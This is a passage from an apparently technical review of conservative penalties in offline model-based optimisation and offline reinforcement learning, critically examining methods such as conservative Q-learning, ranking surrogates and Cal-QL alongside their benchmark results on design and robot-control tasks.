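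Kumar and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the learned policy is worse than the policy that produced the data by at most a certain margin. This margin grows with the sampling error and shrinks with the improvement that the learned policy shows on the recorded data. For a hospital, this is a useful safety guarantee relative to physicians' existing practice, but it doesn't establish how close the learned policy comes to the best available treatment.

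For some problems, no offline method can guarantee a good result, even when a model predicts well on average. Qian and colleagues review proofs of this by Balkanski and others. One proof concerns *maximum coverage*, the problem of choosing a fixed number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. A greedy algorithm with access to the true scores always achieves at least 63% of the best result. A model can also learn to predict almost every score closely from a reasonable number of samples. But the fraction of the best result that any algorithm can guarantee from those samples alone shrinks rapidly towards zero as the problem grows.

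Another proof concerns a family of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, which are also learnable on average and easy to minimise with access to the true values. No algorithm using only samples can guarantee a value much less than 0.5 above the minimum. In each construction, the best inputs depend on a hidden grouping of the variables that barely affects typical scores, so the samples almost never reveal it. These functions were designed as worst cases, and real design problems may be easier. But they show that no penalty weight, ensemble or density model can make up for necessary information missing from the data.

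### Order and level

A lower bound concerns the level of the scores, but a search depends mostly on their order. This suggests training the surrogate to rank designs rather than predict their scores.

In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan and colleagues (2025) train a surrogate with a loss that penalises it for putting recorded designs in the wrong order, then search by ordinary gradient ascent. Their method, RaM, averaged 0.940 on the robot-body task. In earlier tests by Trabucco and colleagues, plain gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate averaged 0.293, although the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

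In the theory of Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026, *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*), a design is near-optimal if its true score is within a chosen distance of the best. They define the *ranking error* as the probability that the surrogate ranks a random near-optimal design below a random worse one, and they limit this error in two ways.

For a surrogate trained on squared error, the argument starts from a pair of designs whose true scores differ by at least γ. To put them in the wrong order, the surrogate must be wrong by at least γ/2 on one of them. It follows that

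ranking error ≤ (4/γ²) × (mean squared error on near-optimal designs + mean squared error on the rest).

If γ is 0.1, the two mean squared errors must add up to less than 0.0025 for this limit to be informative. For a surrogate trained to rank, the limit is the sum of the ranking error on the training pairs, terms for model flexibility and dataset size, and a term for the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter. It has no factor of 1/γ².

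Lyu and colleagues conclude that ranking is provably better when γ is small and the other terms are controlled. But the proof compares two upper bounds, and a method with a worse upper bound can still have a smaller error. In a continuous design space, designs usually fall just inside and just outside the near-optimal group, so no positive γ exists and the bound for squared error is infinite however good the surrogate is. Their final bound for squared error also omits the mismatch term, as if the training data already represented the near-optimal designs.

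Their experiments further support the idea. On a standard two-dimensional test function with three peaks, they trained surrogates on the worst 60% of the designs. The one trained on squared error missed a peak, while their ranking method, DAR, recovered all three. DAR mostly compares the top 20% of recorded designs with the rest. On five design tasks, it had an average rank of 1.6 among seven methods, none of which was a conservative objective model. RaM was second at 2.6. Qian and colleagues report an average rank of 3.1 among 25 methods on five tasks for their method, which learns from artificial search paths built from the data. Rong-Xi Tan is an author of all three papers, so they are not independent evidence.

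A ranking loss leaves the position of an unseen design to extrapolation, just as squared error does, because the design appears in none of the training pairs. Lyu and colleagues show that their upper bound on the ranking error grows with the distance between the near-optimal designs and the data. In their tests, the error rose with distance for all three methods they compared, including DAR. The scale of the scores also still affects gradient ascent, because it sets the length of each step, so both ranking methods rescale the surrogate's output after training.

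The objection is also wrong about the conservative penalty, which already acts on relative scores. Adding 100 to every prediction leaves the penalty unchanged, because the mean on the penalised samples and the mean on the data both rise by 100. Only the squared error sets the overall level of the predictions. The penalty lowers the scores of the samples that the optimiser favours relative to those of the data, and if it lowers them far enough, the ranking changes.

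Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the average advantage of recorded actions over penalised ones is greater in the learned Q-function than in an unpenalised one. On two datasets from the simulated hopping robot, they also compared the score of the recorded action at each recorded state tested with the highest score among a set of random actions. With conservative Q-learning, the recorded action generally scored higher. With an earlier method that restricts the policy but leaves the Q-function unpenalised, the best random action generally scored higher, and on the expert data the gap grew during training until the policy deteriorated. The comparison shows that the penalty changes which actions rank highest, though the random actions tested resemble some of those that conservative Q-learning penalises.

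The new order is not always better, because the penalty also moves down unseen designs whose true scores are excellent, and it can do the same to good measured designs. Suppose A, B and C in the three-input example have accurate measured scores of 1, 2 and 3. After the penalty, their predicted scores are 1.4, 2.25 and 0, so C, the best design in the data, now ranks last.

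## How much value the penalty throws away

The conservative penalty cannot distinguish over-scored inputs from unfamiliar but good ones, so it lowers the scores of both. *Over-conservatism* means scoring good unfamiliar inputs so low that the optimiser rejects them. Levine, Kumar and colleagues concede in their 2020 tutorial that conservative methods can underestimate too much. Critics and defenders disagree mainly about how much value this loses, and whether anyone can set the penalty to the right strength without knowing the true scores.

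### When good data are scarce

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained conservative Q-learning on data from two simulated robots, a two-legged walker and a running half-cheetah. Each dataset had a million samples, of which 50% to 90% came from a policy that acted at random and the rest from an expert policy. Each experiment had four runs of a million updates. The learned policies got worse as the random share rose.

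Some decline would be likely with any method, because the number of expert samples fell from 500,000 to 100,000. Training on the 100,000 expert samples alone would have shown how much harm the random data did, but the study doesn't include this comparison.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations: training draws samples uniformly, so the random ones dominate it, and the penalty grows with the policy's chi-square divergence from the data. If the expert's action falls from 50% of the data in a state to 10%, a policy that always takes that action is under-scored by nine times as much at the same α.

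The second explanation applies only where the expert and the random policy acted in the same states, because the penalty compares actions within a state. They may rarely have done so. When Zhang and colleagues sorted a 90% random dataset into two clusters by state, action and reward, the smaller cluster contained about 95% of the expert samples and at most 110 of the 900,000 random ones. This doesn't prove that the states differed, because actions and rewards also helped to separate the clusters, but it leaves the cause of the decline uncertain.

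Where the two policies overlap, a strong penalty does more harm in control than in design. A design search starts from the best design in the dataset, so if the surrogate scores everything unfamiliar below it, the search returns that design. In control, a very strong penalty ranks actions by how common they are, and the most common behaviour in these mixtures is random.

### Loosening the bound

Zhang and colleagues' remedy gives rare samples more weight and weakens the penalty. They sort the data into clusters, draw samples from small clusters more often, and increase the weight of those samples in the loss. They also multiply the term that raises the scores of recorded actions by 1 + δ:

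α (E[Q(s, a)] with a from the policy − (1 + δ) E[Q(s, a)] with a from the data) + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²].

For a table of scores, and leaving out the sample weights, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q = y − α(π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1) + αδ.

The change adds αδ to the score of every action in the state. This makes the predictions less pessimistic but keeps the actions in the same order, so in this simple case the policy would choose the same action. The result might differ with a neural network, because raising the scores of recorded actions also changes its scores elsewhere.

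In theory, δ is the policy's chi-square divergence from the data, up to a fixed cap. Wherever the divergence is below the cap, δ cancels it and leaves no margin against sampling error. In practice, Zhang and colleagues found that a constant δ made training more stable, but a constant can exceed the divergence. For example, a policy that always takes an action that makes up 90% of the data has a divergence of 0.11, so with δ = 1 this formula scores it 0.89α too high.

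Results on standard datasets are nevertheless good where the data come from mediocre policies. The scores below are scaled so that expert performance is about 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "replay" data are everything that policy encountered during its training. The imitation column gives the scores of a policy trained only to copy the recorded actions.

| Dataset | No penalty | Imitation | Conservative Q-learning | Zhang and colleagues |
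|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, random | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 0.8 | 29.0 | 58.0 | 96.8 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 3.5 | 11.8 | 48.6 | 65.2 |
| Walker, medium | 0.9 | 6.6 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| Walker, medium replay | 1.9 | 11.3 | 26.7 | 46.2 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | −1.9 | 107.0 | 104.8 | 102.6 |
| Walker, expert | −0.3 | 125.7 | 153.9 | 108.3 |

On hopper medium data, the usual penalty raised the score from almost nothing to 58, and the gentler method raised it by another 39 points. So the penalty can help a lot and still be too strong. On the expert data, the gentler method did slightly worse on one robot and much worse on another. Zhang and colleagues took the scores for conservative Q-learning from its original paper instead of rerunning the method, so differences in set-up may explain part of these gaps.

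On their own mixtures of random and expert data, their method's performance declined more slowly than conservative Q-learning's on the walker and the half-cheetah as the random share rose. On the hopper, the two methods performed about equally until the random share reached 90%, where theirs did slightly better.

The study doesn't establish how much of the gain came from δ and how much from the extra weight on rare samples. When Zhang and colleagues varied δ from 0.25 to 4 on two tasks, small values gave poor policies, which suggests that δ matters. With large values, the Q-values grew towards infinity and the reward fell towards zero, so δ itself needs tuning. The formula suggests that large values fail because each step adds αδ to the next target, and with a discount of 0.99 these additions build up to 100αδ.

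### Giving unfamiliar actions a target

The basic penalty has no natural stopping point for an action missing from the data. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) supply one in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. At each update, their method:

1. fits the scores of recorded actions to the usual targets
2. draws several plausible actions for the same state from a generative model of the recorded actions, and takes the highest of their current scores
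3. draws an action from the current policy and trains its score towards that highest score.

The loss is a weighted sum of two squared errors:

λ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²] over the data + (1 − λ) E[(Q(s, a) − y′)²] with a from the policy,

where y′ is the constructed target from the second step. In the theoretical version, y′ is slightly lower than the best recorded action's score.

Suppose the recorded actions in a state score 2 and 5, and the policy proposes an unfamiliar action that scores 9. The basic penalty keeps lowering that score as long as the policy favours the action. The milder method lowers it to about 5 and stops.

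This gives up the lower bound. If the unfamiliar action's true score is −10, the method still over-scores it by 15. The method relies instead on the order of the scores, since an unfamiliar action scored just below the best recorded one will not be chosen. But the margin is small, so a slight error by the network could reverse the order. The method also loses some value, because it still limits an unfamiliar action to 5 when the true score is 8.

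Lyu, Ma and colleagues report their largest gains on data from random and mediocre policies, where over-conservatism should do the most harm. But their method requires a choice of λ and a generative model of the recorded actions. Kumar and colleagues had designed conservative Q-learning to avoid needing such a model. If the model proposes an action outside the data with an inflated score, the error passes into the target.

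### A floor under the penalty

Low predictions can also cause trouble if the agent later learns by acting in the world. Suppose offline training finds a policy whose true value is 0.8, but the penalty has pushed its predicted value down to −3. The agent then tries a poor action and receives 0.1. Because this is much better than −3, training moves the policy towards the poor action, and the agent loses some of what it had learned.

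*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by stopping the downward push at the value of a reference policy. Its loss is

α (E[max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s))] with a from the policy − E[Q(s, a)] on the data) + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²].

V_ref(s) is the reference policy's expected future reward from state s. If the reference is the policy that produced the data, we can estimate V_ref from the rewards that followed each recorded state, without predicting the result of any unfamiliar action. Whenever Q is below V_ref, the maximum of the two is V_ref, which doesn't depend on Q, so the penalty stops lowering Q.

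In the example, if the reference policy is worth 0.5, the penalty stops lowering the good policy's value at 0.5, so a reward of 0.1 no longer looks like an improvement. This floor helps less when the reference is poor. If the reference is the recorded behaviour and is worth −2, the penalty can push scores down to −2, and the poor action with reward 0.1 would again look attractive.

Nakamoto and colleagues report that Cal-QL beat earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks in which the agent continued to learn after offline training. These results support correcting the level of the scores when the agent will receive new rewards, but they are weaker evidence for doing so in a strictly offline problem, where the choice depends on the order of the scores. Kumar and Levine also co-wrote this paper, so the method's own developers consider excessive underestimation worth fixing.

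### Why the data cannot settle the strength

Every one of these repairs has a setting, and the best value depends on true scores that are missing from the data. The earlier one-parameter surrogate, f̂(x) = wx, shows why. Its only data point is x = 1 with a score of 1, and the search ends at 1 + 1/(1 + α). Beyond the data point, the true score might fall as 2 − x or keep rising as x:

| α | Search ends at | True score if it falls | True score if it rises |
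|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

In the falling case, a larger α is always better, and in the rising case the best α is zero. Both cases have the same dataset, so no calculation on it can distinguish them. A designer needs new measurements or prior knowledge of how the score behaves outside the data.

Holding out part of the data, the usual way to choose a setting in machine learning, helps only a little. Randomly held-out designs resemble the training designs, so even a surrogate that gives low scores to everything unfamiliar can predict them well. The designer could instead hold out the highest-scoring designs and check whether the surrogate still ranks them above the rest. This tests for over-conservatism more directly, but only as far from the training data as those designs are.

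If she can make some true measurements, the audit Ma and Zhao propose is a better way to compare penalty strengths. She would train a surrogate at each α, run the full search against each surrogate, and measure the designs the search returns. Otherwise she has to fix the strength in advance.

### One threshold for every task

Trabucco and colleagues fix the threshold τ at 0.5 standard deviations for continuous designs and 2 for discrete ones. This removes the dependence on units, but the right τ still depends on how much real improvement is available.

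Suppose 50 steps of ascent on the true score would raise the average design from the dataset mean to one standard deviation above it. A perfect surrogate would then give the end points an average advantage of 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.5, so training would raise α until the surrogate understated the improvement. A gain this large could easily occur, because the average includes ascents from poor designs, which have the most room to improve.

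The thresholds have also changed between versions of the method. In the 2020 workshop version of *Conservative Objective Models*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues set τ to 0.05 on every task. They tested values from 0 to 0.5 on superconductors and on molecules that act on a biological target. Performance was stable up to about 0.1 and got worse when τ was too large. The later paper used 0.5, the largest value tested in the workshop version, for continuous designs and 2 for discrete ones.

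The two versions differ in other ways too, so a threshold τ that suits every task under one set-up may be wrong under another. The workshop version accounts for how changing the surrogate moves the end points, while the later analysis holds them fixed. The workshop version also penalises the ascent for its distance from the starting design. Its final search runs for 500 steps, and an ensemble of eight networks with different activation functions then picks which design along the path to return.

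The 2021 paper's test of τ suggests the opposite. As described earlier, Trabucco and colleagues found that long searches were more stable with higher values of τ, even though these weaken the penalty. They ran the test on two tasks: choosing the weights of a hopping robot's controller and designing a 50-letter DNA sequence to increase gene expression.

Their code rules out one simple explanation, that τ has the opposite meaning in the experiments. Trabucco's *design baselines* (2020) calls the threshold the "overestimation limit". The scripts that train a surrogate without a penalty set this limit to 10,000 and α to zero, so a higher limit is looser in the code too. The test on the DNA task used limits of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8.

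If the reported trend is right, it cannot continue indefinitely, because an unpenalised surrogate is the extreme case of a loose limit and the same paper found that search on such surrogates became less stable. The best τ would then lie somewhere between very strict and absent. The trend may arise because a very strict limit drives α so high that the surrogate mostly learns to separate recorded designs from penalised ones, and its slope stops being a useful guide to the score. Trabucco and colleagues warn of this effect in the workshop paper, but neither version tests whether it explains the trend. The trend could also be the result of mislabelled curves.

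The code also gives reason to question how the fixed values were chosen. The scripts for the hopper and superconductor tasks train surrogates at limits of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. If the choice of 0.5 drew on the true scores from such runs, it used information an offline designer would not have. That value could still work on new tasks, but the results on these two tasks would be weaker evidence that it does.

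On the superconductor task, whether the penalty helps can depend on the set-up. In the workshop version, the best recorded material had a critical temperature of 73.9, plain gradient ascent reached 89.6, and the conservative model reached 110.0. In the 2021 version, which reports scores on a different scale, the best recorded material scored 0.399, plain ascent reached 0.518, and the conservative model reached 0.439. The penalised search in that version improved on the best recorded material by about a third as much as plain ascent did.

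Trabucco and colleagues had changed several things, including the threshold, the stopping rule and the description of each material, which went from 81 measured properties to counts of 86 chemical elements. The reversal therefore cannot be attributed to τ alone. Still, it shows that the penalty can considerably worsen results on a task where it had previously helped.

### Small datasets

Small datasets make the penalty's strength harder to set, because holding out data to tune it leaves less for training. Overfitting, which Trabucco and colleagues name as an open problem, is also more likely with small datasets, and an overfitted surrogate can satisfy the penalty without learning anything useful.

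A very flexible surrogate could memorise every recorded design and give low scores to everything between them, leaving a narrow peak at each design. Gradient ascent from any of those designs would stop almost at once, so the end points would score no higher than the data and the surrogate would meet any threshold. It would also fit the data perfectly. Both parts of the loss would therefore be low, even though the search would only return the design it started from.

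The networks in these experiments are large enough for such memorising to be a concern. In the hopper task, where each design has 5,126 weights, the surrogate has about 14.7 million parameters, or roughly 4,600 for each of the 3,200 measured scores. The method still found controllers that scored well above the best in the data, so a large network doesn't always overfit in this way.

The choice of α still depends on information about the true score outside the data. Neither the more recent practice problems of Dao, Tran and colleagues (2025) nor the ranking theory of Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) adds to that information.

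### When a strong penalty does little harm

A strong penalty sacrifices little value if the good inputs are close to the data. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, imitation scored 107.0 on expert half-cheetah data and conservative Q-learning scored 104.8. The recorded actions were already good, so there was little to gain by trying others. The penalty sacrifices much more when the data are mostly poor and the best inputs are rare or missing.

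The harm from a bad choice matters too. Suppose an established treatment has a value of 0.6. An unfamiliar one has a 70% chance of being worth 0.9 and a 30% chance of being worth −5, so its expected value is −0.87. If a penalty makes the hospital reject the unfamiliar treatment, the hospital gives up a 70% chance of gaining 0.3 but avoids a 30% chance of losing 5.6.

Now suppose these are two designs, and an engineer can test the unfamiliar one before deciding which to use. If it fails, she keeps the established design and loses only the cost of the test. Her expected result is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81, so rejecting the unfamiliar design untested would be a mistake unless the test costs more than 0.21. The strength of her penalty should therefore depend on how many designs she can test. The molecule results of Yao and colleagues fit this, since their separate critic seemed most useful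 when the designer could build only one or a few designs.

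## What the design and control benchmarks show

A comparison of methods should cover both engineers who can test many designs and those who can build only a few. Trabucco and colleagues cover both when they compare conservative objective models with other methods on seven design tasks. Each method proposes 128 designs, and the paper reports the true scores of the best and the median proposal, averaged over eight trials. The best score is what an engineer gets if she tests all 128 designs, and the median is roughly what she can expect if she builds one at random.

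### Seven design tasks

| Task | What the method designs | Designs it trains on | Source of the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFP | A fluorescent protein, 237 amino acids | 5,000 | Learned model |
| TF Bind 8 | 8 letters of DNA that bind a protein | 32,898 | Measurements of every sequence |
| UTR | 50 letters of DNA that raise gene expression | 140,000 | Learned model |
| Superconductor | A chemical formula, 86 numbers | 17,010 | Learned model |
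| Ant | A four-legged robot's body, 60 numbers | 10,004 | Simulator |
| D'Kitty | Another four-legged robot's body, 56 numbers | 10,004 | Simulator |
| Hopper | A hopping robot's controller, 5,126 numbers | 3,200 | Simulator |

Most of the training sets leave out the best of the known designs, so that the optimiser has something better to find. On Ant and D'Kitty, for example, the surrogates train on the worst 40% of the recorded bodies. Hopper is an exception, because its training set includes all 3,200 recorded controllers.

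The comparison includes plain gradient ascent on a single surrogate and on an ensemble's mean or minimum prediction. It also includes two methods that use generative models, the adaptive sampling method of Brookes and colleagues and model inversion networks. Model inversion networks learn to generate a design from a desired score and are then given a high score as input. Three general-purpose optimisers did worse on average, with best-proposal scores between 0.541 and 0.674.

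The table below gives the published averages over all seven tasks, along with averages recalculated without Hopper.

| Method | Best of 128 | Best, without Hopper | Median | Median, without Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative penalty | 0.985 | 0.81 | 0.590 | 0.63 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.852 | 0.73 | 0.528 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble minimum | 0.829 | 0.74 | 0.529 | 0.58 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.750 | 0.70 | 0.464 | 0.53 |
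| Model inversion networks | 0.745 | 0.81 at most | 0.574 | 0.61 |
| Adaptive sampling | 0.699 | 0.79 | 0.444 | 0.52 |

The penalty had the highest average on both measures. It was the only method whose best proposal beat the best training design on every task. The ensembles did so on every task except Ant, where they scored 0.445 and 0.479 and the best training design scored 0.565.

### Where the lead comes from

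Hopper has a large influence on the best-proposal average because its scores can go far above 1, while scores on the other tasks mostly stay below 1. Trabucco and colleagues report that the penalty scored over 1.3 times as much on Hopper as the next best method, the ensemble mean, which scored 1.586. The penalty's score was therefore about 2.06. Hopper accounts for about half of the penalty's lead over the ensemble mean and nearly all of its lead over adaptive sampling.

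Without Hopper, the penalty's average is only slightly above adaptive sampling's, and model inversion networks may equal it. (Their median Hopper controller scored 0.352, so their best scored at least that much, which limits their average on the other six tasks to 0.81.)

The rest of the lead over plain ascent and the ensembles comes from the two robot bodies. On the four tasks that involve proteins, DNA and superconductors, the best proposals score 0.74 on average with the penalty and 0.76 with either plain ascent or the ensemble mean. The medians are 0.59 with the penalty and 0.63 with either of the others. So the penalty improved results on the three simulated robots and made them slightly worse on the other four tasks.

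A plausible reason is that the robot tasks leave more room for a search to fail badly. On Ant, plain ascent's median proposal scored 0.134, far below the best training design, and the penalty raised this to 0.519. On TF Bind 8, every eight-letter sequence is a valid design, so the search cannot produce an invalid one, and the penalty may only hinder it. The median there was 0.609 with plain ascent and 0.497 with the penalty.

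TF Bind 8 also shows that beating the best training design can mean little. The surrogates train on the worse half of all possible sequences, so nearly every sequence in the other half beats everything in the training data. A random set of 128 sequences would almost certainly include a better one, and its median score would be about 0.44. The penalty's median is modestly better than that, and adaptive sampling's median of 0.428 is no better.

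GFP and UTR barely separate the methods. On GFP, the best proposals from eight of the ten methods scored 0.864 or 0.865, and on UTR the best proposals from all ten scored between 0.684 and 0.707.

The penalty did clearly worse on Superconductor, where its median proposal scored 0.386, below plain ascent's 0.476 and the best training design's 0.399. Its median was also below the best training design on Ant, and far below it on Hopper, at 0.375 compared with 1.0. On these three tasks, an engineer would typically have done better to reuse the best training design than to build one of the penalty's proposals at random.

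The large gain on Hopper therefore depends on testing many controllers. Trabucco and colleagues varied the number of tests from 1 to 128 and found that the penalty came close to its best result with 55 tests. Plain ascent needed about twice as many to reach its own, lower best. Luck may also contribute to the best scores, because each controller's score comes from a single simulated run.

The results are also weak evidence about ensembles that discount uncertainty. The ensemble mean, which applies no discount for disagreement, did about as well as the minimum, so the ensembles' advantage over plain ascent may come from averaging out the errors of individual networks. The comparison leaves out stronger discounts, such as the mean minus several standard deviations, and Fu and Levine's NEMO.

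All the tests come from the team that developed the penalty. Trabucco and colleagues took the other methods' results from their own benchmark paper and, as the last section described, may have used true scores to choose the penalty's threshold.

### When a learned model supplies the true score

For GFP, UTR and Superconductor, the benchmark scores proposed designs with a model trained on the full dataset, including designs hidden from the methods. It treats the model's predictions as the true scores, and nobody makes the designs to check them. The models predict well on held-out records, with rank correlations of 0.85 for GFP, 0.86 for UTR and 0.92 for Superconductor. But an optimiser's proposals may not resemble the training data the way those records do.

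The scoring model can therefore over-score unrealistic materials, just as the surrogate can. If both over-score the same material, a method that finds it will get a high score. The two models are fairly likely to share errors because they learn from overlapping data. Such errors could partly explain plain ascent's advantage on Superconductor, and the designs it found may have been ones that the penalty correctly steered the search away from. Shared errors cannot explain why the penalty did worse on TF Bind 8, where every score is a real measurement.

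The Superconductor model is a random forest, so it cannot predict a score above the highest in its training data. This prevents absurdly high scores, but it also means the model would underestimate any material better than those in that data.

Comparisons with the best training design have another problem on GFP and Superconductor, because the training designs were scored in the laboratory and the proposals were scored by the model. The best superconductor found with the penalty scored 0.439 and the best training design 0.399, but if the model had scored both, the difference might have been larger, smaller or reversed. On UTR, the mismatch was large enough that Trabucco and colleagues replaced the recorded scores with the model's predictions.

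The published version of the benchmark, *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022), relies less on learned models for scoring. Six of its eight tasks have exact scores from measurements, simulators or training the proposed neural network. The exceptions are Superconductor and a new task of finding an active drug molecule, which has only 1,093 training examples. The published version no longer includes GFP and UTR.

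Design-Bench acknowledges that learned models may score some designs wrongly, but considers this acceptable in a benchmark that anyone can run. It presents its tasks as realistically difficult tests, not as attempts to solve the real problems. This is reasonable for developing methods, but it means that a high score on the Superconductor task is not evidence of a better superconductor.

### How long the search can run

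Trabucco and colleagues measured the true score after every step on two tasks. Those measurements are the source of the finding mentioned earlier, that the score peaks and then declines under plain ascent but holds under the penalised search.

A steady score is useful only if it is also good. If the surrogate is flat or peaks near the starting design, extra search steps will change nothing. The result on Hopper is more valuable because the best proposals scored about twice as much as the best recorded controller.

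In the 2020 workshop version, Trabucco and colleagues followed the search for 500 steps on four tasks. On all four, the penalised search stayed near its best for longer than plain ascent, but they acknowledge that even its designs eventually left the valid region.

For this reason, the early version used an ensemble of eight separate, unpenalised networks to decide when to stop. It scored each design along the penalised search's path by the lowest of the eight predictions, and returned the design with the highest score.

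An ordinary ensemble, in which all the networks had the same structure, did this badly. The networks' predictions kept rising as the search continued, so the ensemble usually chose the last design. This is a practical example of the shared errors discussed earlier. Trabucco and colleagues got better results by giving each network a different layer with bounded outputs. They describe this as an empirical trick that needs further study.

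The combined method had mixed results. Each score below is the best of 128 proposals, averaged over 16 trials, in the task's own units.

| Task | Best recorded | Best generative method | Plain ascent | Penalty with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFP | 3.15 | 3.41 | 2.89 | 3.31 |
| Molecule activity | 6.56 | 6.51 | 6.40 | 6.88 |
| Superconductor | 73.9 | 80.2 | 89.6 | 110.0 |
| Hopper | 1,362 | 746 | 1,051 | 2,396 |
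| Ant | 108.5 | 393.0 | 399.9 | 378.8 |
| D'Kitty | 215.9 | 376.3 | 390.7 | 341.4 |

The paper says that an unpenalised surrogate performs poorly in every case, but on Ant and D'Kitty plain ascent had the highest average of the five methods tested and the penalty had the lowest. In the 2021 version, these two tasks were among the penalty's successes. On Superconductor, as the last section described, the change went the other way. Both the tasks and the method changed between versions, so the reversals could have several causes. Of the five tasks in both versions, only Hopper shows a large gain from the penalty each time, so it is the most convincing result as well as the most influential.

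All these results are true scores, so they show whether a search found better designs, but not whether the surrogate predicted their scores correctly. The 2021 paper doesn't report the gap between predicted and true scores, even in its appendices. The workshop paper does plot some predictions. For Hopper, the scale of that plot reaches 10,000, while the plot of true scores reaches only 3,000. But the paper doesn't specify whether the surrogate that made those predictions had the penalty. These design experiments therefore support the claim that the penalty can improve the search, but they don't directly test whether it prevents over-scoring.

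### Hardware accelerators and newer tests

*Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (2021) tests the penalty on a more practical problem, the design of chips built to speed up particular kinds of computation. Engineers usually search for good designs by running a slow simulator many times. The paper's method, PRIME, instead trains a conservative surrogate on designs that have already been simulated.

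On average, PRIME's designs performed 2.46 times as well as the best recorded design and about 1.54 times as well as those from the best search that used the simulator. When one accelerator had to serve several applications, or an application that was not in the data, PRIME's designs performed 1.2 times as well as those from simulator-driven search, and PRIME used 99% less simulation time.

These are large gains on a useful problem, but they don't all come from the conservative penalty. PRIME is also trained on infeasible designs, which are recorded designs that do not work. These show where scores should be low, whereas an ordinary conservative objective model treats unfamiliar designs as doubtful without such evidence. The comparison with simulator-driven search also depends on how good that search was. The paper notes that a stronger search could use PRIME to propose designs and then simulate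 them.

PRIME's results may carry over best to settings where failures are recorded. A laboratory that keeps its failed experiments could use them in the same way, but many datasets contain only designs that worked well enough for someone to measure.

Newer benchmarks have widened the range of design problems. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses tasks from SOO-Bench, a benchmark released the same year. The goal is to find spacecraft trajectories to Saturn, Mercury and a comet that need as little total change in velocity as possible. The Saturn and comet tasks have 22 variables each, far fewer than Hopper's 5,126. Each trajectory's score can be calculated, which avoids the problem of using a learned model to evaluate the results.

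SOO-Bench also includes stability, which Trabucco and colleagues studied separately, in the standard evaluation of methods that search on a surrogate. Methods that work only when someone stops the search at the right moment should therefore score lower.

More recent papers by Lyu and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues summarise results by each method's average rank across tasks, which stops one task with unusually high scores from dominating. Ranking the methods this way would make the penalty look less impressive in the 2021 results, where its best proposals came first on Hopper and second on UTR, but sixth of ten on TF Bind 8 and no better than sixth on Superconductor. However, average rank treats a tiny difference on GFP the same as a large one on Hopper.

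Neither summary is enough on its own for choosing a method. The 2021 results are a good reason to try the penalty on problems like Hopper, with thousands of variables and where a search easily produces useless designs. They suggest starting with plain ascent or an ensemble when nearly every possible design is valid.

### Predicted and actual value in control

Control experiments provide direct evidence on prediction, which the design studies lack. Kumar and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour from simulated robots. They compared it with imitation, an ordinary algorithm without the penalty, and BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions but does not penalise the Q-function.

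The penalty helped most when the data mixed good and bad behaviour or when the policy had to combine parts of different recordings. The scores below show some of the best and worst cases. For the hopper and half-cheetah, a score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Dataset | Imitation | No penalty | BEAR | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, random and expert | 1.3 | 53.0 | 24.6 | 92.5 |
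| Hopper, random and expert | 10.1 | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 111.9 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
| Medium-sized maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.2 |
| Large maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.8 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 33.8 | 0 | 13.1 | 49.8 |
| Robotic hand with a pen, cloned data | 56.9 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

In the mazes, no single recording shows the best route to the goal, so copying recorded behaviour isn't enough. A Q-function can learn that the end of one recording leads to the start of another. Conservative Q-learning was the only method to make real progress in the mazes, although it still failed most of the time in the large one. Imitation did better than conservative Q-learning on the pen task and equally well on one of the hopper datasets, so a designer should compare results with imitation before crediting the penalty.

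In the published results for the two-legged walker, each of the five comparison methods has exactly the same score on the medium replay data as on the mixture of medium and expert data. At least one of these rows is probably a copying mistake, so the penalty's lead on the mixture, 98.7 compared with 11.3 for imitation, is unreliable.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the penalty on five Atari games. With 1% of the recorded play, it beat the two comparison methods on all five games, and on Q\*bert it scored 14,012 against 384 for the better of the two. With 10% of the data, its lead on Q\*bert was smaller, at 13,856 to 8,624, and it lost on two of the other games. Larger datasets leave fewer gaps for an optimiser to exploit, so the penalty may help less.

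Comparing predicted and actual policy values measures over-scoring directly. An earlier section described this comparison for conservative Q-learning and an ensemble of 20, and the full results add smaller ensembles and BEAR. Positive numbers mean the method predicted too high a value.

| Hopper data | Conservative Q-learning | BEAR | 2 networks | 4 networks | 10 networks | 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
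| Medium and expert | −43 | 66 | 3.7 million | 2.9 million | 320,000 | 24,000 |
| Medium replay | −11 | 1,399 | 15 million | 60,000 | 8,900 | 2,500 |
| Medium | −7 | 4 | 26 trillion | 438 million | 1.1 trillion | 885,000 |

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a hopper that earns 2.4 points per step has a total discounted future reward of about 240. On that scale, an underestimate of 43 is substantial, and an overestimate in the millions means training has failed. On the medium data, ten networks did far worse than four, so the figures don't show a steady benefit from adding networks at these sizes.

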